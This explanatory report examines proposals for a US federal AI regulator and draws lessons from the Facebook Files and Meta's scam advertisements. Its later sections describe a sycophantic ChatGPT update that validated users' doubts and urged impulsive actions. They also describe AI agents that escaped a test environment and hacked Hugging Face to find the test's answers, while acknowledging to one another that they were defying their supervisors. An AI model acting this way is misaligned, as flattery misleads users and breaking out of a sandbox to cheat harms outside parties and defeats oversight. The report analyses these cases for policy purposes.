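# A federal agency for advanced AI: the proposals, and the lessons of social-media regulation

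## Who oversees advanced AI today, and what a federal agency can do

Scholars, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed a single federal body to regulate the most capable AI systems in the United States. Whether to create one, and what exactly it would regulate, have been open questions since 2021. The economist Anton Korinek made one of the first detailed arguments for such a body, drawing on the Facebook Files, internal documents that showed what the company knew about harms from its platforms. Social media is the obvious precedent. Congress never set up a dedicated regulator for it, while Britain and the European Union passed broad laws and put regulators in charge of enforcing them.

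Proposals for a federal AI agency differ widely in what powers the agency would have and which part of an AI company's work those powers would cover. Some would require a company to get permission before training a large model, while others would have officials license private auditors and never examine a model themselves.

### What an agency is

A federal agency is a government body that Congress creates by statute, and it has only the powers that statute gives it. One familiar example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees car safety. According to ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), NHTSA staff run cars into walls with crash-test dummies inside, analyse the results, share them with the public and set national safety standards.

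Those standards are binding rules, and writing such rules is usually an agency's most far-reaching power. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the serious objections and issues a final rule, which has the force of law. This often takes more than a year.

A statute can also let the agency demand documents and data from a company, send in inspectors, require a licence, order the company to correct a fault, and fine it for breaking the rules. Few agencies have all these powers. NHTSA can order a recall, but carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets the standards and need no permission to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration has more power over new drugs, which no company may sell until the agency approves them.

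A company that objects to a rule or a fine can go to court. Judges can strike a rule down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give adequate reasons. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Congress would therefore do well to state explicitly any power it wants an AI regulator to have.

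An executive agency answers to the president, who can dismiss its head at will. The president could remove the heads of independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, only for cause until the Supreme Court largely ended that protection in June 2026.

### A model's life, from training to output

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so several bills instead use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation (such as 10^26 operations) above which legal duties apply. Some drafters also consider company size. A discussion draft that House members released in June 2026 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*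 (2026).

Development of such a model covers training it, modifying it, and using it inside the company before release. The company runs huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training makes the model better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. By this time, the company's staff may already be using it to write software or to help with research on its successor.

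Deployment begins when the company makes the model available to people outside it, whether through an app, through a paid connection to other firms' software, or as a file anyone can download. An output is what the deployed model then produces for a user, such as an answer about a rash or a flight booking. These stages don't always happen in order, since a company that retrains a released model is doing development again.

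Developers may finish a model some time before releasing it to the public. Federal testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave the testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that the tests would reveal the models' underlying capabilities.

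The stage at which a rule applies therefore determines which dangers a regulator can act on. A rule on deployment does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, however capable the model is. A rule on outputs applies even later, but has the advantage of addressing harm that has already happened. A rule on development applies early enough to cover in-house models, but officials must then judge a system before anyone knows most of what people will do with it.

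### Before the fact and after the fact

Regulations also differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. Before-the-fact regulation sets a requirement that people must meet before they begin an activity, such as passing a driving test before driving alone. After-the-fact regulation imposes penalties or compensation once harm has occurred, as when a driver who carelessly knocks down a cyclist has to pay for the injuries.

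A licence to train or release an AI model would be a before-the-fact rule, while a lawsuit over a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is an after-the-fact remedy. Before-the-fact rules delay harmless products along with harmful ones, and they depend on how well the regulator knows what to check. After-the-fact remedies require a victim who can trace the harm to its source and a company that can pay for it, so they work badly for harms too large for any company to pay for.

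When a government intervenes and which stage of an AI system's life it regulates are separate choices. It could require tests before training, internal use or release, and it could fine a developer for careless security during development as readily as for a harmful output.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general statute on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, and had passed mainly narrower provisions. *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Brooks Pierce, reported the same position a year later. The August edition of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by another law firm, includes dozens of bills but only one enacted law,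 the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. It places no duty on companies that train frontier models.

Existing agencies apply their own laws to AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about an AI product, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's authority over car safety extends to self-driving cars. Under this arrangement, officials who know a field oversee the use of AI in it. It suits general-purpose models less well, because they belong to no field until someone puts them to use, and none of these agencies is responsible for examining the models themselves.

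According to the policy group Center Forward (2026), some states have responded to that gap with their own frontier AI laws, including California, whose SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

### CAISI, the federal testing body

The federal body that works most closely with frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was set up under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and standards.

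Companies work with the center by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first agreements in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A developer supplies a model before or after its release, and evaluators, joined by experts from other parts of government, test the abilities that bear on national security, in classified settings if necessary. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

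CAISI thus does something like NHTSA's crash tests but not the rest of NHTSA's job. It cannot set a binding standard, hold back a release or require a company to hand over a model. Other parts of the government have occasionally used stronger measures, most visibly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to one company's models. But as Akin Gump explains, an executive order from the same month expressly rules out mandatory licensing and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

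The center is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

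The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the company agreements and the House draft use the older name. Citing two anonymous former officials, the Associated Press reported in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

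Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for how the center now works day to day. It is much clearer that CAISI is vulnerable to this sort of change, because no statute fixes its duties. An administration can rename it, redirect it or stop its publications without asking Congress. *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the House draft would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year. Even then, it would oversee private auditors but could not block a model's release.

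### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a few pages of recommendations for legislation. It advises Congress against creating a "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and recommends relying on existing regulators with expertise in their subjects and on industry-led standards.

The framework is a non-binding list that contains no orders to federal agencies, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. CSET traces the framework to an executive order of December 2025, which called for recommendations on a uniform national policy after Congress had failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The framework's main purpose is to limit those laws.

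The White House asked Congress to override state laws in three areas, and they correspond closely to the stages of a model's life:

- States should not regulate the development of AI at all, because development crosses state lines and bears on foreign policy and national security.
- They should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.
- They should not penalise a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model.

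States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the safety of children.

Combined with the advice against a new rulemaking body, the first item would leave frontier development with very little oversight, because states would lose the authority to regulate it and existing federal agencies mostly regulate particular products and uses. The framework does call for national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for possible dangers in consultation with developers, but this places no duty on any company. CSET notes that frontier risks are not a major focus of the document, and infers from its light-touch approach that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating these areas without regulating them federally.

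The White House has a good reason to want AI development regulated nationally. A developer in California sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules for training it would be costly and might conflict. It does not follow that the national rules should be minimal, or that an existing agency should write them. The sponsors of the House draft accept much of the argument against separate state rules, but they still want federal duties for developers.

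CSET read the framework as an opening move in a negotiation with Congress. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 and will take control of them in January 2027. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, a report for Newsweek, gives them at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House.

Those majorities let Democrats decide which AI bills come to a vote in committee. They fall well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). So a statute creating an AI agency before 2029 would almost certainly need either President Trump's acceptance or many Republican votes. Democrats also haven't settled on a bill. Akin Gump reports that when the House draft appeared in June, the House Democratic commission on AI declined to support it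 in that form, although Democrats were among the draft's sponsors.

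## What the Facebook Files showed

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked first on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. Before she left in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal drew on them for a series of articles, the Facebook Files, which began on 13 September 2021. According to *The Facebook Files* (Horwitz, Wells and colleagues, 2021), the documents included research reports, online discussions among employees and drafts of presentations to senior management.

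Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell their investors. One of the lawyers explained in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* that a listed company may not lie to investors and that a 2010 statute protects people who report such lies. The complaints therefore presented concerns about teenagers' health and human trafficking as evidence that Facebook had misled its shareholders. Haugen gave her name in a television interview that October and testified to a Senate subcommittee the same week. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which a consortium of news organisations then reviewed, according to The Washington Post (2021). This second wave of reporting became known as the Facebook Papers.

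The Journal's central finding was that Facebook knew "in acute detail" about harmful flaws in its platforms. A memo can establish what managers knew and decided, but showing that a product made people ill or angry requires a well-designed study, and few of the documents were studies of that kind.

### Instagram and teenage girls

The best-known line in the files comes from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made it public on 14 September.

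The figure came from a survey of Instagram users aged 13 and over. The survey asked each person whether they had had each of six randomly chosen bad experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who had had at least one were then asked about a single experience, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered the follow-up on body image, according to notes that Facebook later added to the slides. About a third chose "worse". *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), by Facebook's head of research, reported that 22% chose "better" and 45.5% "no impact".

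"One in three" therefore meant about 50 girls at most, all of whom were already unhappy with their bodies. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of its size would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way. In another internal survey, which the campaign group Fairplay summarised, 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram.

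The figures on suicide also describe a small subgroup. Wells and colleagues reported that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. The survey covered 2,605 teenagers, and by Facebook's count 16 of them gave that answer. One of Haugen's complaints to the SEC cited research in which 13.5% of teen girls on Instagram said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury. But among girls who already had such thoughts, Facebook's breakdown was 38% "better" and 49% "no impact", which leaves 13% for "worse". The complaint appears to misstate a share of this small group as a share of all teen girls on Instagram.

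Researchers also wrote on a slide that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted". The reaction came from focus groups with 40 teenagers whom the researchers had recruited because they were struggling. The moderators' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

Facebook was right that none of this could prove that Instagram harms girls, but it can't prove that Instagram helps them either. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 issues more of the struggling girls answered "better" than "worse", but those answers are self-reports from the same survey. Wells and colleagues mention more promising research from 2021, in which Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of what they had seen and for how long. The two presentations that Facebook released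 are from 2019, so they don't include this research.

The documents are better evidence of how the company behaved. In a trial called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on users' photos, and in 2020 staff told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that they had seen no change in overall well-being. Senior executives still argued for launching the feature, because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. The company introduced it as an option in May 2021. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted publicly that it changed little about how people felt. That August two senators asked for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages but none of the studies, and said it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

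### The 2018 change to the News Feed

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main personalised stream of posts, would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff memos and training videos also show a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and employees feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

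The company measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Four significant comments were therefore worth more than a hundred likes, so a post that started an argument among a few people could outscore one that many people liked.

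Tests in August 2018 found that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although people spent less time on the platform. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Much of the evidence about politics was second-hand and came from politicians and publishers, who have an interest in blaming an algorithm for what they choose to post. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that a Polish party's social media team had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% and attributed the change to the new algorithm. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that divisive posts did best, but his company depended on Facebook for traffic.

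Facebook's experiments with undoing part of the change are more persuasive. The algorithm boosted posts that it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the weaker boost for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In a memo that April, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions.

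Such clear records of a company weighing a safety measure against engagement are rare. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that the ranking change caused polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why Facebook declined to extend a fix that had worked in tests. In August 2021, well over a year after Stepanov's memo, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

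### Vaccine misinformation

In mid-March 2021 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would try to push 50 million people towards Covid-19 vaccines. For more than a month his own researchers warned that anti-vaccine comments were filling the posts Facebook wanted to promote, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *How Mark Zuckerberg’s plans to ‘get America vaccinated’ were undermined by… Facebook* (2021).

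Staff did not know how large the problem was. One memo estimated that roughly 41% of comments on English-language vaccine posts risked discouraging vaccination, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook's Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* (2021). Company research from February put the share that was anti-vaccine or reluctant as high as 60%. On 2 March an employee wrote that Facebook's ability to detect such comments was "bad in English" and "basically non-existent elsewhere". In an earlier internal study, which BNN Bloomberg (2021) described, Facebook divided its American users into 638 segments and found that 10 of them produced half of all vaccine-hesitant content.

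Researchers also ran an experiment in which they ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of expected engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12% less content that fact-checkers had debunked and 8% more from authoritative health organisations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (2021). Staff expected the changes to launch quickly, but Facebook shelved some of the suggestions and carried out others in April. It ignored a proposal to turn off comments on vaccine posts until it could police those comments. The company replied that it had needed time to consider the changes and had since made considerable progress.

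The Journal concluded that Zuckerberg "couldn't steer the platform as he wanted", a line that Korinek later quoted in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. This is only partly right. Facebook lacked software that could recognise anti-vaccine comments in most languages, but it had a ranking change that worked, which it was slow to use, and a crude way of stopping the comments, which it never used. How much this mattered for public health is unknown, because the experiment measured what people saw, not whether they got vaccinated.

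### Traffickers and cartels

Facebook's own investigators supplied the evidence on trafficking. In October 2019 they wrote that the platform enabled "all three stages of the human exploitation lifecycle" (recruitment, facilitation and exploitation). They described agencies using profiles, pages and private messages to trade domestic servants. The harm is clear without a survey, but their findings don't show how many people were affected.

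The company acted only after the BBC made enquiries and Apple threatened to remove Facebook from its App Store. According to DW, staff later wrote in an internal report that Facebook had known about the problem before then. In October 2021 CNN still found Instagram accounts offering domestic servants for sale. The Journal also judged the company's action against drug cartels inadequate, despite efforts by some employees. Stone replied, in FOX6's *Facebook defends efforts to combat human trafficking, crime*, that Facebook arguably had more experts working on such crime than any other consumer technology company, and that they had disrupted gangs and traffickers.

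Facebook was generally worse at policing content in languages other than English. Staff wrote that much anti-Muslim content went unflagged because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, the software that recognises prohibited posts. An internal study estimated that Facebook acted against only about 2% of hate speech. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, responded that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to 0.05%. Both figures could be accurate, because Facebook defined prevalence as hate speech's share of what users view. But only Facebook could calculate the figures, and it decided which to publish.

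### Independent studies of harm

A media researcher writing for Digital Wellbeing argued that the Instagram slides were not a "smoking gun" and that published research pointed to small effects, some of them positive. The better studies since then have generally found small average effects, though some have found real harm.

Facebook opened to US colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the average effect of losing a job, and the pattern suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. This is much better evidence of causation than the 2019 slides. But the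 students were college-aged and used a simple website that had no algorithmic News Feed for almost all of that period.

For the 2020 US election, academics designed experiments that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, ran on its platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably differ. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy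 sources, again with no detectable effect on polarisation. Facebook's data scientists thus seem to have been right about the kind of content that reshares spread, but the results don't support the further claim that a nastier feed makes the public more divided, at least over three months.

These experiments could not test whether the 2018 change made politicians nastier, because they altered individuals' feeds while parties and publishers kept writing for the ordinary algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily adjusted its ordinary feed to reduce misinformation around the election, which would have made the comparison group's feed better than usual.

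Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported another part of the same project, in which adults deactivated their Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks. Compared with people who stopped for only a week, Facebook users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations and Instagram users' by 0.04. The gain on Instagram came mainly from women under 25.

None of these experiments covered children. Capraro and colleagues (2025) asked more than 120 researchers, with a wide range of views, to judge 26 claims about smartphones, social media and adolescents. Nearly all agreed that social media use among girls may be associated with dissatisfaction with their bodies. An association doesn't establish which causes the other, and there is little direct evidence about causation in teenagers. Instagram probably makes some girls feel worse, but nobody has established how many.

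### The scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters reported on another cache of Meta's internal documents, which showed that the company had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Jeff Horwitz, who had worked on the Facebook Files, wrote the article. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists it among the winning entries.

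The total included illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but would not give a corrected figure. A narrower internal estimate covered only advertisements with clear signs of fraud. Meta was showing users 15 billion of these a day and earning about $7 billion a year from them, around 4% of its 2024 revenue.

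Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which Stone said were meant to make them less competitive. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

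The documents on China come closest to an experiment. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. After Zuckerberg became involved, the company told the team to pause and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta says that Zuckerberg ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide and that the team was always temporary.

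Managers had also compared the cost of enforcement with the potential fines. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

Taiwan required platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%. But Meta showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved there.

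### What outsiders could see

Meta's response to regulators in Japan shows how little outsiders can learn from what a company makes public. Japanese officials judged the company by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Their stated aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said this was not misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. But the officials' test now measured how well Meta had cleaned up those searches. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, concluded that regulators need access to internal information, because a company will otherwise show them whatever it wants them to see.

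Haugen had made the same case to the Senate in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), comparing regulating Facebook from outside to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway, without ever crash-testing one. Independent scientists had the same difficulty. Facebook's executives liked to cite Oxford studies that found little correlation between social media use and depression, but Andrew Przybylski, who led that research, told the Journal that "we can't study the active ingredient" because the companies held the data.

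The decisive evidence was inside the company, and the public saw it because employees leaked it or, later, because lawsuits made documents public at trials in 2026. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have read the Instagram research in 2019, almost two years before the Journal published it. Its staff would also have noticed how weak that research was. If they could also order tests, they could have required a better study. Facebook was able to re-rank vaccine posts for 6,000 people, so it could have run a similar trial on what Instagram showed to teenagers.

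This kind of access could make companies reluctant to look for problems in their own products. Facebook told the senators that confidentiality encouraged frank discussion. That explanation was self-serving, but employees may well write less if they expect officials to read it. An agency would therefore need the authority to require research as well as to collect existing documents.

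## From Facebook's feed to advanced AI: direct control and social control

An official who could read Facebook's internal research would still have to work out what kind of failure it recorded. A company may be unable to make its system do what the company wants, or the system may work as intended but harm other people. In an essay for Brookings, Korinek separates these two problems because they call for different solutions.

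Direct control is an operator's ability to make its AI system do what the operator wants. Korinek's examples of its failure include an Amazon résumé-screening system that was biased against women and a Microsoft chatbot that quickly began posting offensive tweets. Social control is society's ability to ensure that the aims companies give AI systems fit the public interest. It fails when a system does what its operator wants but harms the public. Economists call such harms externalities, meaning effects on people who never agreed to them and get no compensation.

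Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, refined the distinction, using the word "alignment" instead of "control". They divided the operator's task into three steps: working out its own goal, conveying that goal to the system, and getting the system to carry it out. A mistake at any step is a failure of direct alignment. If a man tells his phone to "call Jon" late at night and it rings his boss instead of his brother Jonathan, the mistake occurred at the second step, conveying the goal.

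It is harder to say what society wants. When three people vote on three options, a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, which leaves no overall winner. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask that AI systems respect only those choices on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. This limits what a regulator can do in the name of social control. Almost everyone wants traffickers off Instagram, but people disagree about how much angry political argument a news feed should show.

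### How one measure crowds out the rest

Both kinds of failure can arise because a system that pursues one measure will sacrifice whatever that measure leaves out. Korinek illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes Facebook's 2018 formula for ranking posts in the news feed. For each post, software estimated the probability that a user would like it, comment on it or share it, multiplied each probability by the points for that action, and added the results. Posts then appeared roughly in order of their scores.

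The table applies this formula to three invented posts, with 1 point for a like and 30 for a significant comment, and leaves out the multipliers for personal connections. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, which means many insults would qualify. The last column shows how the user would rate each post out of ten afterwards.

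| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a significant comment | Score | User's later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political insult | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 | 2 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 7 |
| Clinic's vaccine notice | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 8 |

The feed shows the posts in the reverse of the order the user would choose. This happens because the formula has no term for the last column, not because the software favours insults. Cutting a comment's value from 30 points to 3 would put the photo first, with 0.23, but the insult (0.17) would still rank above the clinic's notice (0.115). Facebook made a similar change in 2020, when it cut the value of a reshare from 30 points to 1.5 but kept a high value for comments. Narayanan suspects that this further advantaged posts that provoke arguments.

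Real users' preferences can differ from their behaviour in the same way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured political posts that were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and that users were less likely to say they preferred the political posts it chose. But ranking by stated preference might show people more posts that confirmed what they already believed.

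Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, expressed the Midas argument mathematically. In their example, a feed's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. If revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, the total value is 16. When the system pursues only revenue and engagement quality, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. But the system continues, because it can still increase those two values by reducing the others. It stops when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two have fallen to zero (assuming they can go no lower). The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

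Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that whenever such a process settles, everything the measure omits has fallen to its minimum, and they identified conditions under which the total loss has no limit. Their proof assumes that the goods compete for something scarce and that the measure stays fixed. They found that a designer who revises the measure at regular intervals can do much better. Facebook revised its formula but was reluctant to make changes that reduced engagement.

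### Which kind of failure was it?

In a Brookings essay, Korinek treats the vaccine campaign as a failure of direct control. That description fits Facebook's inability to detect anti-vaccine comments reliably, but the company's delay in adopting an effective ranking change was a failure of social control.

The engagement ranking also belongs in both categories. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer called Mark, who builds a feed to maximise engagement and later learns that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, he specified his goal too narrowly and direct control has failed. If he carries on regardless, social control has failed, although the software is the same. The 2020 election experiments cast doubt on whether feeds have this effect, but the distinction applies to any side effect.

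Facebook seems to have moved from one kind of failure to the other. The 2018 ranking change worked against its stated aim, but by 2020 managers knew this and still made further fixes conditional on their effect on engagement. Narayanan gives another example from early 2021, when Facebook trained software to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first successful version suppressed such posts but made people open the app less often, so Facebook adopted a weaker one.

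Chatbots that flatter their users raise the same question about intent. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which weakened the main training signal and earlier safeguards against flattery. This was a failure of direct control that came from training the model on a measure of users' approval.

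A company might also deliberately keep a chatbot flattering because people like it. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted the flattering model more, even though flattery made their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who were offered a choice picked the flattering version because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. A developer that keeps the flattery so that customers return has full direct control, and the failure is one of social control.

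Eight state attorneys general made roughly that accusation in October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it has stronger protections for young people than many of its competitors. The states have not yet proved their case, and internal records will probably be the best evidence of what the company intended.

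In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had left a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found experts divided over what to call this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said that the agent had done what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

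Hobbhahn's reading is more convincing. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, so direct control failed. The incident also had a social side, because the victim was an outside company with no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests. A developer that suffers only part of the harm from an escape has too little reason to spend money preventing one.

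### Different failures, different remedies

Failures of direct control call for research and testing. Korinek argues in a Brookings essay for public research funding because private companies have most of the computing power and expertise but too little incentive to do research that benefits everyone. Testing has limits because engineers can sometimes explain a single decision by a neural network but can't foresee all the decisions it will make. Regulation also couldn't have given Facebook the detector it lacked in March 2021, although it could have required the company to switch off comments on vaccine posts.

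Social failures require rules and incentives. Korinek and Balwit discuss bans, minimum standards, taxes on harmful activities and rights for injured people to sue. They also suggest impact assessments, like the environmental studies done before an airport is built, because a company may have little reason to look for harms that fall on others. Better technology alone won't solve a social failure and could make it worse, because better direct control will help a company that wants engagement above all else get more of it.

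Many cases are mixed, so regulators can't always wait to find out which kind of failure occurred. Korinek and Balwit propose applying some rules to AI systems as well as to the companies that run them. A rule against biased lending software, for example, applies whether the bias was accidental or deliberate. It may be easier to enforce than a rule for human loan officers, whose individual decisions are harder to check. The company's intentions still matter when a court or regulator sets the penalty.

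### What carries over from Facebook

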